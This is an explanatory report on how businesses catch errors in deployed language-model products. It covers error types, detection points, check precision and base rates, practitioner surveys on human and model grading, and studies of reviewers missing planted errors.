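# How Businesses Catch Errors in Deployed AI Models

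## What counts as an error in production, and what does it take to catch one?

Large language models generate text from patterns they learned in training. Businesses build them into customer-service chatbots, search pages, tools that summarize records, and software that carries out tasks with little supervision. A system is in production once real users or business processes depend on it. Whoever runs the system has to find the model's mistakes. Staff can read samples of the output, and software can compare answers with source documents. A second model can grade the first model's output, and engineers can watch the live system for odd patterns, though customers sometimes notice a mistake before the business does.

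Businesses need to check AI models for errors after launch, even if they tested them beforehand. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives two reasons. Pre-release tests mostly run in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. A model can also respond differently to the same input on two occasions, so a good test result does not guarantee a good answer next time. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and finds that the field's methods, and even its vocabulary, are still immature.

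A business also has to judge the whole product, which combines the model with instructions (the prompt), documents, an interface and a setting in which people use it. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build such products. One product transcribes conversations between doctors and patients, where a small slip in wording could reverse a diagnosis. A business can learn little about that risk from a model's exam scores.

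### Kinds of error

A model's mistakes are usually called "hallucinations", but the term is too broad to be useful on its own. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) applies it to content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory, or fabricated without a reliable basis. Businesses need narrower categories to catch errors, because a check that finds one kind can miss another.

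A model can err by making a statement that contradicts the facts. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of nearly 100,000 claims, gives a clear example from spring 2026. One of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but the web pages it cited described a loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit.

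A statement is unsupported if it has no basis in the sources the model was given, whether or not it is true. In the same audit, an Overview included the claim that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the ticketing site AXS, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS.

An omission leaves out something the user needed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an incomplete list of required documents, and defines what is needed as what a competent expert would consider necessary for the task. Omissions are hard to catch by reading only the answer, because every sentence in it can be true and well sourced.

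Wrong actions come from agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as search, databases or code. For example, a refund agent might call the correct refund tool, in the correct format, with another customer's order number. *ToolMATH* (2026), a test of tool use, labels this as an error in which the value has a valid type but is wrong. It also labels calls to tools that do not exist. Ordinary software will usually reject those calls, but it has no basis for rejecting the wrong order number. *ToolHACE* (2026) adds a related fault, in which the model offers or refers to an action that none of its tools can perform. A travel assistant with no booking tool could offer to book a room, for instance, and the guest would arrive without a reservation.

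A regression is a drop in quality caused by a change to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software. A company might shorten its chatbot's instructions to make the answers briefer, and find that answers about refunds no longer mention the deadline. Each bad answer looks like an ordinary omission, so the company can detect the regression only by comparing answers over time. The change may also happen at a supplier. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well models detect fabricated citations. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, on the same test set and under the same model name. They attribute the difference to drift in the hosted service.

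The boundaries between these kinds of error vary from one scheme to another. ToolHACE counts omissions as hallucinations, while many other schemes do not. Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of citation checkers depends on whether a real paper listed under the wrong conference counts as a hallucination. An error rate is therefore nearly meaningless without a definition of what counts as an error, and two vendors' rates are rarely comparable.

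### Grounded answers can be false

Many business systems rely on retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input so that the model can base its answer on them. Groundedness is the degree to which those documents support the answer. A grounded answer can still be wrong if the documents contain errors.

Suppose a shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30 last month but did not update its help page. The shop's chatbot retrieves the page and answers "60 days". The answer is grounded in the page but false. To catch the error, someone has to know the current policy, because the answer matches the page.

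A correct answer can also link to a source that does not fully support it. Oumi, an AI startup, analyzed Google's AI Overviews and found about nine in ten answers accurate. The Decoder reported that, in this analysis, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers when Google used its Gemini 2 model and 56% when it used Gemini 3, even though accuracy had improved.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that 89.0% of 98,020 claims agreed with the cited pages. Another 7.0% had no support there, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and in 1.4% the cited pages conflicted with each other. For example, one Overview dated a film to 2024, as Netflix did, but *The Hollywood Reporter* gave 2023. These figures measure fidelity to sources, so the 89% is not an estimate of the same thing as Oumi's nine in ten. The unsupported share may be somewhat overstated, because the auditors did not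 collect text from YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, which the Overviews often cite.

### Where an error can be caught

The shop's wrong answer about returns passes several points at which someone or something could stop it.

The earliest chance to catch the error is before release, in offline evaluation, when the team runs the system on a fixed set of cases. The team would catch it only if the set includes a question about returns and the expected answer is up to date. In this example the system would probably pass, because the policy changed after launch.

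Next, the output may pass through a guardrail, an automatic check that can block or change it before the user sees it. The check has to run quickly, using only the information available at that moment, which here is the outdated page.

After the answer has gone out, a person may find it in a spot check, which is a review of a sample of outputs. If the shop reviews 1% of its answers at random, any single wrong answer has a 99% chance of being missed. A repeated error is much more likely to be caught. Live monitoring covers the whole stream of outputs. Software scores real outputs (online evaluation), tracks complaints, and stores a trace of each request. The trace records the request's inputs, intermediate steps, tool calls and output, so it would let an engineer see that the "60 days" came from the help page.

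The last point at which an error can be caught is outside the company, after it has already harmed someone. A customer may discover it when a cashier refuses a coat returned on day 45, or a journalist or judge may get involved. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reported one such case in June 2026.

People who sell or discuss these measures often fail to distinguish four jobs. Preventing means reducing the number of errors, for instance by using retrieval to give the model better material. Detecting means finding out that a particular output is wrong. Blocking means keeping that output from the user, which first requires some form of fast detection. Correcting means repairing the answer, its consequences and, ideally, its cause. A company that installs retrieval prevents some errors but still has no way of knowing which of its remaining answers are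 wrong.

Detecting an error does not guarantee that it gets corrected, either. Some of the teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had plenty of evaluation data but could not act on it, because they could not tell whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model was at fault. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in Microsoft's records. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents examined, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of incidents by changing code. Under time pressure, they preferred quicker remedies, such as returning to an earlier version or improvising a fix for the symptom.

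### How good is a check?

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that a check flags, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that it leaves unflagged. To judge how far to trust a flag, a reviewer needs a third measure, precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong.

Suppose a company's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 2% are wrong, and the company runs a check with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The day's results look like this:

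| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Right answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The check catches 160 of the 200 errors, misses the other 40, and raises 490 false alarms. Its precision is about 25%, since 160 of its 650 flags are correct.

Whether that is good depends on what happens to the flagged answers. If the company withholds them all, the share of wrong answers among those that reach users falls from 2% to about 0.4%, but 490 good answers are also withheld each day. If a person spends two minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take almost 22 hours a day. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging the check, because a check that never flagged anything would classify 98% of answers correctly, compared with 94.7% for this one.

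The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × error rate) / [sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)]

A check's precision depends heavily on the error rate. If 20% of answers are wrong, the same check flags 1,600 errors and 400 correct answers, for a precision of 80%. If only 0.2% are wrong, it flags 16 errors and 499 correct answers, and precision falls to 3%. This happens because there are far fewer errors to catch, while the number of correct answers that could be flagged by mistake remains large. When a company improves its model, a smaller share of the check's flags are therefore real errors. Psychologists call ignoring this effect the base-rate fallacy, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces the same problem through the evaluation of automatic detectors.

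When errors are rare, improving specificity usually helps more than improving sensitivity. In the 2% example, raising specificity from 95% to 99% would lift precision to 62%, while perfect sensitivity would lift it only to 29%.

The worked example is not especially pessimistic. Kim and colleagues calculated how precise citation checkers would be if 2% of references were fabricated. Among the independent tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best precision, about 16%. It matched the example's 95% specificity but caught fewer than half of the fabrications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of them but wrongly flagged 16% of genuine references, so its precision was about 10%. GPT-5.1's precision was 4%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and most of the test's fabrications were synthetic, so the exact values will not carry over to other settings. Specificity also depends on the prompt, and rewording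 it alone changed false alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. Kim and colleagues conclude that every flag still needs human review.

When precision is low, many alerts are false alarms, and dealing with them wears people out. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a standard text for engineers who run large services, warns that staff who receive too many alerts start to skim or ignore them, including the real ones.

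A manager who took the 650 flags as the number of errors would also misstate the error rate, reporting 6.5% when the true rate is 2%. The distortion is worse for very rare events. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of items are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so about half of all flags are false. The Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects for this. It adds specificity to the share of outputs flagged, subtracts 1, and divides the result by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the worked example, this gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, the true rate.

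But the company has to know the check's sensitivity and specificity, and sensitivity is hard to measure. It depends on how many errors the check missed, and those 40 errors are scattered among 9,350 unflagged answers. A reviewer who reads 100 of those answers at random will find no errors about two times in three.

### Why ordinary alarms stay quiet

Software companies have monitored their live systems for decades, but most standard alarms check whether a service is running consistently, not whether it still works as intended. Rao and colleagues call these two kinds of checks operational monitoring and functionality monitoring. Google's text recommends watching four signals: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the system is to capacity. A chatbot can give the wrong returns period in fluent English, in under a second, without affecting any of these signals.

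A server can return a success code with the wrong content, a kind of error Google recognized before chatbots made it common. Only a test of the whole system, from request to response, will reveal the error. Such a test is simple when a request has one right response, but much harder when customers phrase a question in thousands of ways and many different answers would be acceptable.

In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) call failures that trigger standard alarms "loud" and all others "silent". The two work for a company, Metriqual, and their catalog has only five entries, but one clearly shows how a failure can be silent. In their own test setup, software that passed requests to several models began mixing up separate conversations under heavy load. Nearly every conversation stayed coherent with 5 simultaneous sessions, but only about 28% did with 100. Every request still returned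 a success code, and Pandey and Singh noticed the problem because they happened to be scoring the content of the replies.

In 14.5% of the serious generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied at Microsoft, the service returned bad content without raising an error, or a content filter misfired. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of all Microsoft's generative AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, compared with 13.7% for its other cloud services. Some of that gap exists because the generative AI services were newer. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software.

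## What do businesses say they do to find errors?

Few companies have published incident records like Microsoft's, so most evidence about how businesses look for errors comes from surveys and interviews in which staff describe their own work. Most respondents say people check at least some of the output. In two surveys, about half also reported using models to check other models' output. Nearly all teams with agents in production record what those agents do, but fewer than half score the live answers.

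The samples are small or self-selected, and companies that sell checking tools ran some of the surveys. None of the studies measured how many errors a method caught, so they can show which checks are common but not which ones work.

### How much of the checking do people do?

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied how teams build and check agents that real users depend on. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in production or in a pilot. The abstract reports that 74% of production agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". That phrase is stronger than the survey can support, though *Characterizing Agents in Production*, the version for a 2026 machine learning conference, repeats it.

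In an optional second part, the survey asked people to select every method built into their system that gave them confidence in its output. It did not ask which method they relied on most. Only 31 people with deployed systems answered the question. Of these, 23 (74%) selected a method that involves people, 16 (52%) selected one that uses a model, and 13 (42%) selected fixed rules, such as a grammar check or a rule written by a specialist.

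Each category is also broader than it sounds. The human methods included expert review and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, so a team whose only human check was red teaming would count toward the 74%. The model-based methods included model graders, which are language models that score another model's output, and simpler techniques, such as asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers. The share of teams using model graders may therefore be lower than 52%.

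The sample was also small. With 31 answers, the true figure for human checking could plausibly lie anywhere between 57% and 86%, even if the sample had been random. It was not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited people through their professional networks, a university course and events for people who build agents.

The interviews are better evidence that people play the central role in finding errors. Pan and colleagues found that every interviewed team that used a model grader also used human review. Typically, the grader gives each answer a confidence score, and the team sends experts the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. One team used no automated checks and adjusted each client's agent by hand in response to feedback.

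Often someone checks the agent's work as part of their ordinary job. For example, one agent recommends ways to fix a malfunctioning online service, and an engineer decides whether to carry them out. Among 60 survey respondents with deployed agents, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. Just over half of the deployed agents serve a company's own employees, who can often spot a mistake before it reaches a customer.

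The interviews that van der Maden and colleagues held between February and May 2025 gave similar results. Seventeen of their 19 interviewees collected feedback from users, and 15 worked with experts, such as lawyers who checked legal answers. Thirteen had tried automated tests of some kind, but only three were actively using model graders. One of the three used a grader to check whether a chatbot's answers were grounded in the retrieved documents. Another interviewee had rejected graders because their scores were impossible to trace to a reason.

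In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* (2026), a survey of 1,340 people from November and December 2025, model graders were nearly as common as human review (53.3% versus 59.8%). LangChain sells software for building, recording and evaluating agents, and 63% of its respondents work in technology, so the sample may include unusually many people comfortable with automated checking.

In earlier studies, teams also relied on people to find errors. Van der Maden and colleagues summarize a study by Nahar and colleagues, who held 26 interviews and collected 332 survey responses at Microsoft. According to that summary, manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' effort, only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, and 46.5% reported choosing their metrics ad hoc. In an older study of text-generating systems from before the current wave of language models, Zhou and colleagues found that 71% of practitioners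 trusted manual inspection over automated methods.

### Why so few teams have a test set

Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark set, the collection of tasks with expected outputs that offline evaluation normally uses. They relied instead on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare the results of giving different users different versions of a product. Of the other five teams, one built its benchmark set from scratch with answers from experts, and four built theirs from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

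The teams had practical reasons for this. Regulated industries have little public data to build on. Two teams, one working on insurance approvals, spent months collecting and labeling examples. A company that customizes its agent for each client would need a new set of examples each time, because its clients use different tools and even dialects.

Sometimes nobody can tell quickly whether an answer was right. Software that writes code is an exception because its code can be tested. The insurance team learned of mistakes only through their consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. By then, the agent may have made the same mistake many times.

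Test sets, where they exist, are often informal. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners who worked on products such as banking chatbots and summaries of call-center conversations. Some teams sorted their test questions by difficulty to see whether a change had broken the easy cases. Teams with customer-facing products also tested irrelevant questions, because real users "try anything". Teams also put considerable effort into testing for harmful or brand-damaging outputs, and sometimes hired outside firms to help.

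Even so, the tests missed many problems. Colleagues, testers and early users kept running into cases that the developers had not anticipated. The developers then added a rule to the prompt, tried a few examples and waited for the next problem. One developer spent two months adjusting prompts, then had to settle for what the team had.

### The case for "vibe checks"

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 12 of whom began with what the industry calls a vibe check. In a vibe check, a developer tries a range of requests, reads the answers and forms an impression of whether they are good enough. Several of the 12 described it apologetically, as a gut feeling or unscientific.

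Van der Maden and colleagues argue that the practice deserves more respect, that it is a sensible adaptation to how language models behave, and that better metrics will not make it obsolete. A general-purpose model's score on a public benchmark is little help in judging a narrow product, and one interviewee called such benchmarks nearly useless. Many tasks have no single correct answer, and users can reasonably disagree about which answers are good. Conventional metrics produce a number without indicating what to do about it. New evaluation frameworks may take a small team more time to learn than they ever save.

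Informal checks can also pick up qualities that a team has not yet learned to measure. One interviewee building a creative writing assistant ran the same prompts for many fictional characters and marked each result in a large spreadsheet, based on whether a line sounded like something the character would say aloud. Another developer noted what he liked and disliked about generated stories, then turned those reactions into explicit criteria. In both cases the judgment remained subjective, but the developer could apply it again to the next version.

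The argument is strongest for tone, style and usefulness, and weaker for facts, because a developer who doesn't know a shop's current return period will not notice that "60 days" is wrong.

Vibe checks are also hard to repeat. Only three of the interviewees could explain at all clearly what they did in one. To notice a regression, a team has to compare new answers with old ones, which is hard to do from a remembered impression. Van der Maden and colleagues present informal checks as a first step, which teams should write down and gradually make more systematic.

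The researchers interviewed people about their practices but did not observe them, so they cannot say how many errors a vibe check finds. They recruited some participants through their own networks, which probably brought in people already interested in evaluation. Their field, human–computer interaction, has long favored qualitative methods, and they acknowledge that their backgrounds shape how they read the interviews.

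### The results-actionability gap

Seventeen of the 19 interviewees described some difficulty working out what to change after their team found errors. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap.

Sometimes the feedback is too general to show what needs fixing. One team tested a chatbot with a range of users, and a young Black woman said it sounded patronizing. The team took this seriously, but couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona, the length of its answers or the order of the conversation.

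A thumbs-down button has the same weakness. An interviewee who worked on legal research said that an answer can go wrong in several ways, and a single negative vote does not show which one occurred. Some teams add a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction.

Developers and users may disagree on whether there was an error. In one test, a voice assistant did something only loosely related to the request. The technical staff considered this a bug, but the user was delighted and thought the assistant had done exactly what they asked.

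Even a precise result can be hard to act on, because the error may come from the product's prompt, its retrieval, the model, or some combination of these. Each has its own settings, and a product with six settings and three options for each has 729 possible combinations. One interviewee said they had to develop a separate set of tests to find out which part of the system had caused a poor result.

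A trace can help a team narrow down the cause of a bad answer. If retrieval never found the right document, rewording the prompt is unlikely to help. If the model had the document but didn't use it, the team can leave the retrieval system alone. But each trace covers only one answer, so a team with a low average score still has to find out whether the bad answers share a cause.

The gap is also partly organizational. One interviewee asked colleagues what they would do if their product scored 0.5 for groundedness, and whether they would ever withdraw it over a bad score. The best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. Another said the company discovered problems late in development, launched the product anyway, and never went back to fix them.

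Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning for this before collecting any data. For each part of the product, the team should write down the most likely failure, how it would notice that failure, and what it could change in response. It should then change one thing at a time and record the effect.

This advice is reasonable but harder to follow than it sounds. A new prompt may work only with a new retrieval setting, so a team that tests them separately would reject both. Small improvements are also hard to tell from chance. If a chatbot answers 40 of 50 test questions correctly before a change and 42 afterward, the team has learned very little about whether the change helped.

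Larger companies have the same problem. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports on a survey by Sinch, a communications platform, of 2,527 senior decision-makers, which found that 74% of enterprises had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch. The most common trigger was exposure of customer data, followed by hallucinations or risk to the brand. In 16% of cases, the company acted because it could not diagnose what had gone wrong.

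The share was even higher, at 81%, among companies with the most mature rules for governing AI. Those companies may be better at noticing trouble, or they may have more agents that could fail. A count of withdrawals can't show which explanation is right.

### Most businesses record more than they check

In LangChain's survey, 89% of respondents had some form of observability, meaning tools that record what a system is doing. About 62% kept traces detailed enough to inspect an agent's individual steps and tool calls. Evaluation was less common, with 52.4% testing offline and 37.3% scoring outputs from live use. Almost three in ten did not evaluate their agents at all.

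The 57% of respondents who had agents in production did somewhat better. Among them, 94% had some observability, 71.5% had full traces and 44.8% scored live outputs, while 22.8% did no evaluation. At least 49% of this group therefore record what their agents do without scoring live outputs. They can investigate a mistake once someone reports it, but recording alone does not detect wrong answers.

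A June 2026 survey suggests that this gap has not closed. The technology news site VentureBeat asked 157 organizations with at least 100 employees what their live monitoring was designed to watch (*The agent evaluation gap*, 2026). Of these, 51% monitored only whether the agent was working, and only 23% ran automatic checks on whether its answers were right. Most of the rest reviewed outputs occasionally or didn't know.

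Testing before release does not make up for this. In VentureBeat's June survey, half of the organizations had released an agent or feature within the past year that passed their internal evaluation and then failed a customer. A quarter had done so more than once. Only 5% said they fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most common complaint was that its results did not match real use.

Businesses may also overestimate how much they catch. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by Splunk, which sells monitoring software, of 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries. About 85% considered it important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they could reliably catch this. Yet 56% had no way to measure the quality of their agents' output.

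If all respondents were asked both questions, at least 14% said both that they reliably catch hallucinations and that they cannot measure output quality. It is hard to see how they would know their checks are reliable, since a check's reliability depends on how many errors it misses.

Part of the difficulty is deciding whose job this is. In the same survey, 38% said their organization had not settled who is responsible for a misbehaving agent. It could be the team that built the model, the engineers who run the service, or the security staff. About half also said their monitoring tools were not designed for AI.

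### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

Four of these studies have figures that look comparable. A dash means that the study gives no equivalent figure.

| Study | Who answered | People check outputs | Models check outputs | Automatic checks on live outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Maden and colleagues, early 2025 | 19 interviewees | 15 of 19 (experts) | 3 of 19 | — |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | 31 people with deployed agents | 74% | 52% | — |
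| LangChain, late 2025 | 1,340 people, 57% with agents in production | 60% | 53% | 37% (45% of those in production) |
| VentureBeat, June 2026 | 157 organizations with at least 100 employees | — | — | 23% |

Averaging the 74% and the 60% would not give a reliable estimate of how many businesses use human checks, because the two surveys divided their respondents differently. Pan and colleagues counted anyone with a deployed system who selected at least one human method. LangChain gives its figure while discussing organizations that run evaluations, and 29.5% of its respondents run none. If the 60% applies only to those that do, it amounts to about 42% of the full sample.

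The two surveys' figures for model checks are close, at 52% and 53%, but this may be a coincidence, because one covers a broad family of techniques and the other covers only model graders. The share in the interviews was much lower, 3 of 19. The interviews took place several months earlier, with people who worked on many kinds of language model products, whereas the surveys asked about agents.

The figures in the last column are also hard to compare. LangChain's 45% covers any scoring of live outputs, which might mean grading a small sample overnight, while VentureBeat's 23% covers checks that run in real time. Nearly half of LangChain's respondents work at companies with fewer than 100 people, which VentureBeat excluded.

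Pooling the answers would not solve these problems, because LangChain's 1,340 responses would far outnumber the 31 from Pan and colleagues. The result would mostly describe people who chose to answer a toolmaker's survey. They probably pay more attention to evaluation than the average business does, so even the larger samples may overstate how common these checks are.

Comparing answers within a single survey is safer because the same people answered both questions, so differences between samples cannot explain the result. LangChain's respondents were much more likely to record their agents' behavior than to score it.

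### Are businesses planning to drop human review?

VentureBeat also asked whether organizations would let an agent deploy changes to code or systems based only on automated evaluation, without human approval. This question is narrower than whether anyone reads a chatbot's answers. A company could require a person to approve every software change but never check what its chatbot tells customers, or do the reverse.

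In June 2026, 34% of organizations already allowed this for low-risk agents, and 33% were working to allow it within a year (66% combined, after rounding). Another 22% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. Larger companies were slightly more willing than smaller ones, though only 57 respondents came from organizations with 2,500 or more employees.

By August, support for letting AI agents make production changes seemed to have fallen. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that 56% of respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents allowed such changes or planned to, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

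The August figure of 56% excludes organizations that do not deploy autonomous agents, so it is not directly comparable to June's 66%. Among all 140 August respondents, 27% allowed unreviewed changes and another 20% were working toward them, for a total of 47%, which is the closer comparison.

It is unclear how much of that fall is real, because each survey drew on a different group of volunteers. The August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases. This does not explain the change by itself, since support also fell among people with that authority, from 88% in July to 61% in August. But the share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that quickly, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

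Experience may have made some companies more careful. In August, 61% of respondents whose organizations test before release said they had seen an agent or feature pass those tests and then fail a customer within the past year. In June, the figure was about 54%, excluding organizations that ran no such tests. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and Plumb notes that the survey does not establish why views changed.

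Judging by their spending plans, businesses seem likely to keep using human reviewers. When asked in August which area of reliability spending would grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents chose human review and 21% chose automated evaluation. A company can expand both, for instance by letting low-risk changes through automatically and giving its reviewers more time for the risky ones.

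## How well do people catch errors when they check outputs?

Businesses organize human review in three main ways. A person can approve every output before it takes effect. A reviewer can spot-check a random sample, usually after the answers have gone out. Or software can send reviewers mainly the outputs with the lowest confidence scores. All three depend on the reviewer recognizing errors, and in experiments people often miss them.

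### Approval, spot checks and routing

Approval seems safest because someone sees every error, but it takes time. Researchers at Dartmouth analyzed 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care doctors, and compared AI-drafted replies with real ones. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend more time editing the drafts than they would have spent writing replies themselves. Where that happens, careful approval cancels the savings the business wanted from the model, and staff have a reason to approve quickly.

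Spot checks cost less, but they work poorly when errors are rare. If a share *p* of answers is wrong and a reviewer reads *n* answers at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Chance that 100 answers include an error | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |

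For rare errors, the number in the last column is roughly 3 divided by the error rate. By the same calculation, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 100 answers can't rule out an error rate of nearly 3%. Reviewers need to read more answers to measure the error rate than to find one error. If 2 answers in a sample of 100 are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

Teams use routing to try to focus reviewers' time on the outputs that contain errors. At two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, one working on insurance approvals and the other on incidents in live computer systems, experts check the answers that a model grader scores as low-confidence, plus a random sample of the rest.

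The random share lets a team estimate how often answers the grader marked as probably fine are wrong, and notice if the grader gets worse. Pan and colleagues don't give the teams' cutoffs or sampling rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, 200 of them wrong. The grader marks 1,000 answers as low-confidence, and these include 120 of the errors. The other 9,000 answers contain 80 errors that no expert would see without random checks. If experts also read 300 of those answers at random, they will find only two or three errors a day, but about 80 over a month, which is enough for a team to estimate the error rate and track changes in the grader.

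Confident mistakes are common. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker and tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). They sent the 280 sentences it was least confident about to human raters recruited online. The raters' majority vote was right on 71.3% of those sentences and the fact-checker on 60.5%, so using the raters' verdicts there raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. But these figures imply that the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes in all, and that about 125 of them were in verdicts it was confident about. People would not see those mistakes if they checked only low-confidence verdicts.

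*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on six kinds of financial document work and calculated how much of the output a person would have to read to keep the remaining errors below 1%. If the tool stated no confidence, the person would have to read everything, because they had no basis for skipping any of it. If the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. Ahuja is an independent researcher who worked alone and used mostly synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. When the models summarized real investment filings, their confidence scores separated right from wrong output barely better than chance (0.52, where 0.5 is chance).

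Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, also found that routing by confidence worked less well on prose with no reference answer. Much of what businesses generate is prose of this kind. A team that reads only its low-confidence answers has no way to discover that the routing is working less well.

### Do reviewers recognize the errors they see?

The table above assumes that people always catch errors when they check outputs. Biro and colleagues tested this assumption with doctors in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 (summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*). Twenty primary care doctors each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. One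 misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

On average, the doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed each error, and only one caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least a fifth must have edited each draft and still left the error in. Edits were therefore not a reliable sign of careful review.

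Afterward, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts. The study was small, and no real patient was at risk, which may have made the doctors less careful. But catching errors was easier in one way, because serious errors were common, appearing in more than a fifth of the drafts.

If 2% of answers are wrong, a spot-checker who catches only one error in three, as these doctors did, has a 49% chance of finding an error in a sample of 100 answers, compared with 87% for one who catches every error. If 0.1% are wrong, the spot-checker who catches one in three has to read about 9,000 answers instead of 3,000 to have the same chance of finding an error.

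In real use, doctors seem to filter out some of the bad drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) covers 1,570 messages for which doctors had AI drafts. The 132 drafts they used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 in those they discarded. A few kinds of omission, such as failing to escalate a patient's care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. That would fit the simulation, but the difference is one or two messages, and an automated pipeline counted the errors.

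Programmers also missed most of the hidden errors in one experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases, even though the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

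In 79% of the cases where participants failed to resolve the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

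The most encouraging results come from law. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked whether debt-collection cases in which the defendant had never responded met a list of legal requirements. For half of the groups' reviews, an AI assistant gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the filings. The assisted students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. However, they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right.

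The legal task was easier to check than a patient message or a block of code because each question was narrow, the answer was yes or no, and the relevant passage was already on the screen. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, while staff lawyers at the Los Angeles court that supplied the cases spend about four. The court had rejected none of the cases in a sample of 92, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. The court's reviewers had no AI recommendations to rely on, so trust in AI can't be the only reason people miss errors, and some are missed for lack of time.

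In customer service, the best field evidence concerns what people can repair rather than what they notice. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Software passed a chat to a worker when the AI could not solve the problem or when the customer became upset. Workers preserved service quality when the AI was stuck on a problem but were less effective with customers who were already frustrated. The researchers planted no errors, so the experiment can't show how many of the AI's confident wrong answers a worker would have spotted.

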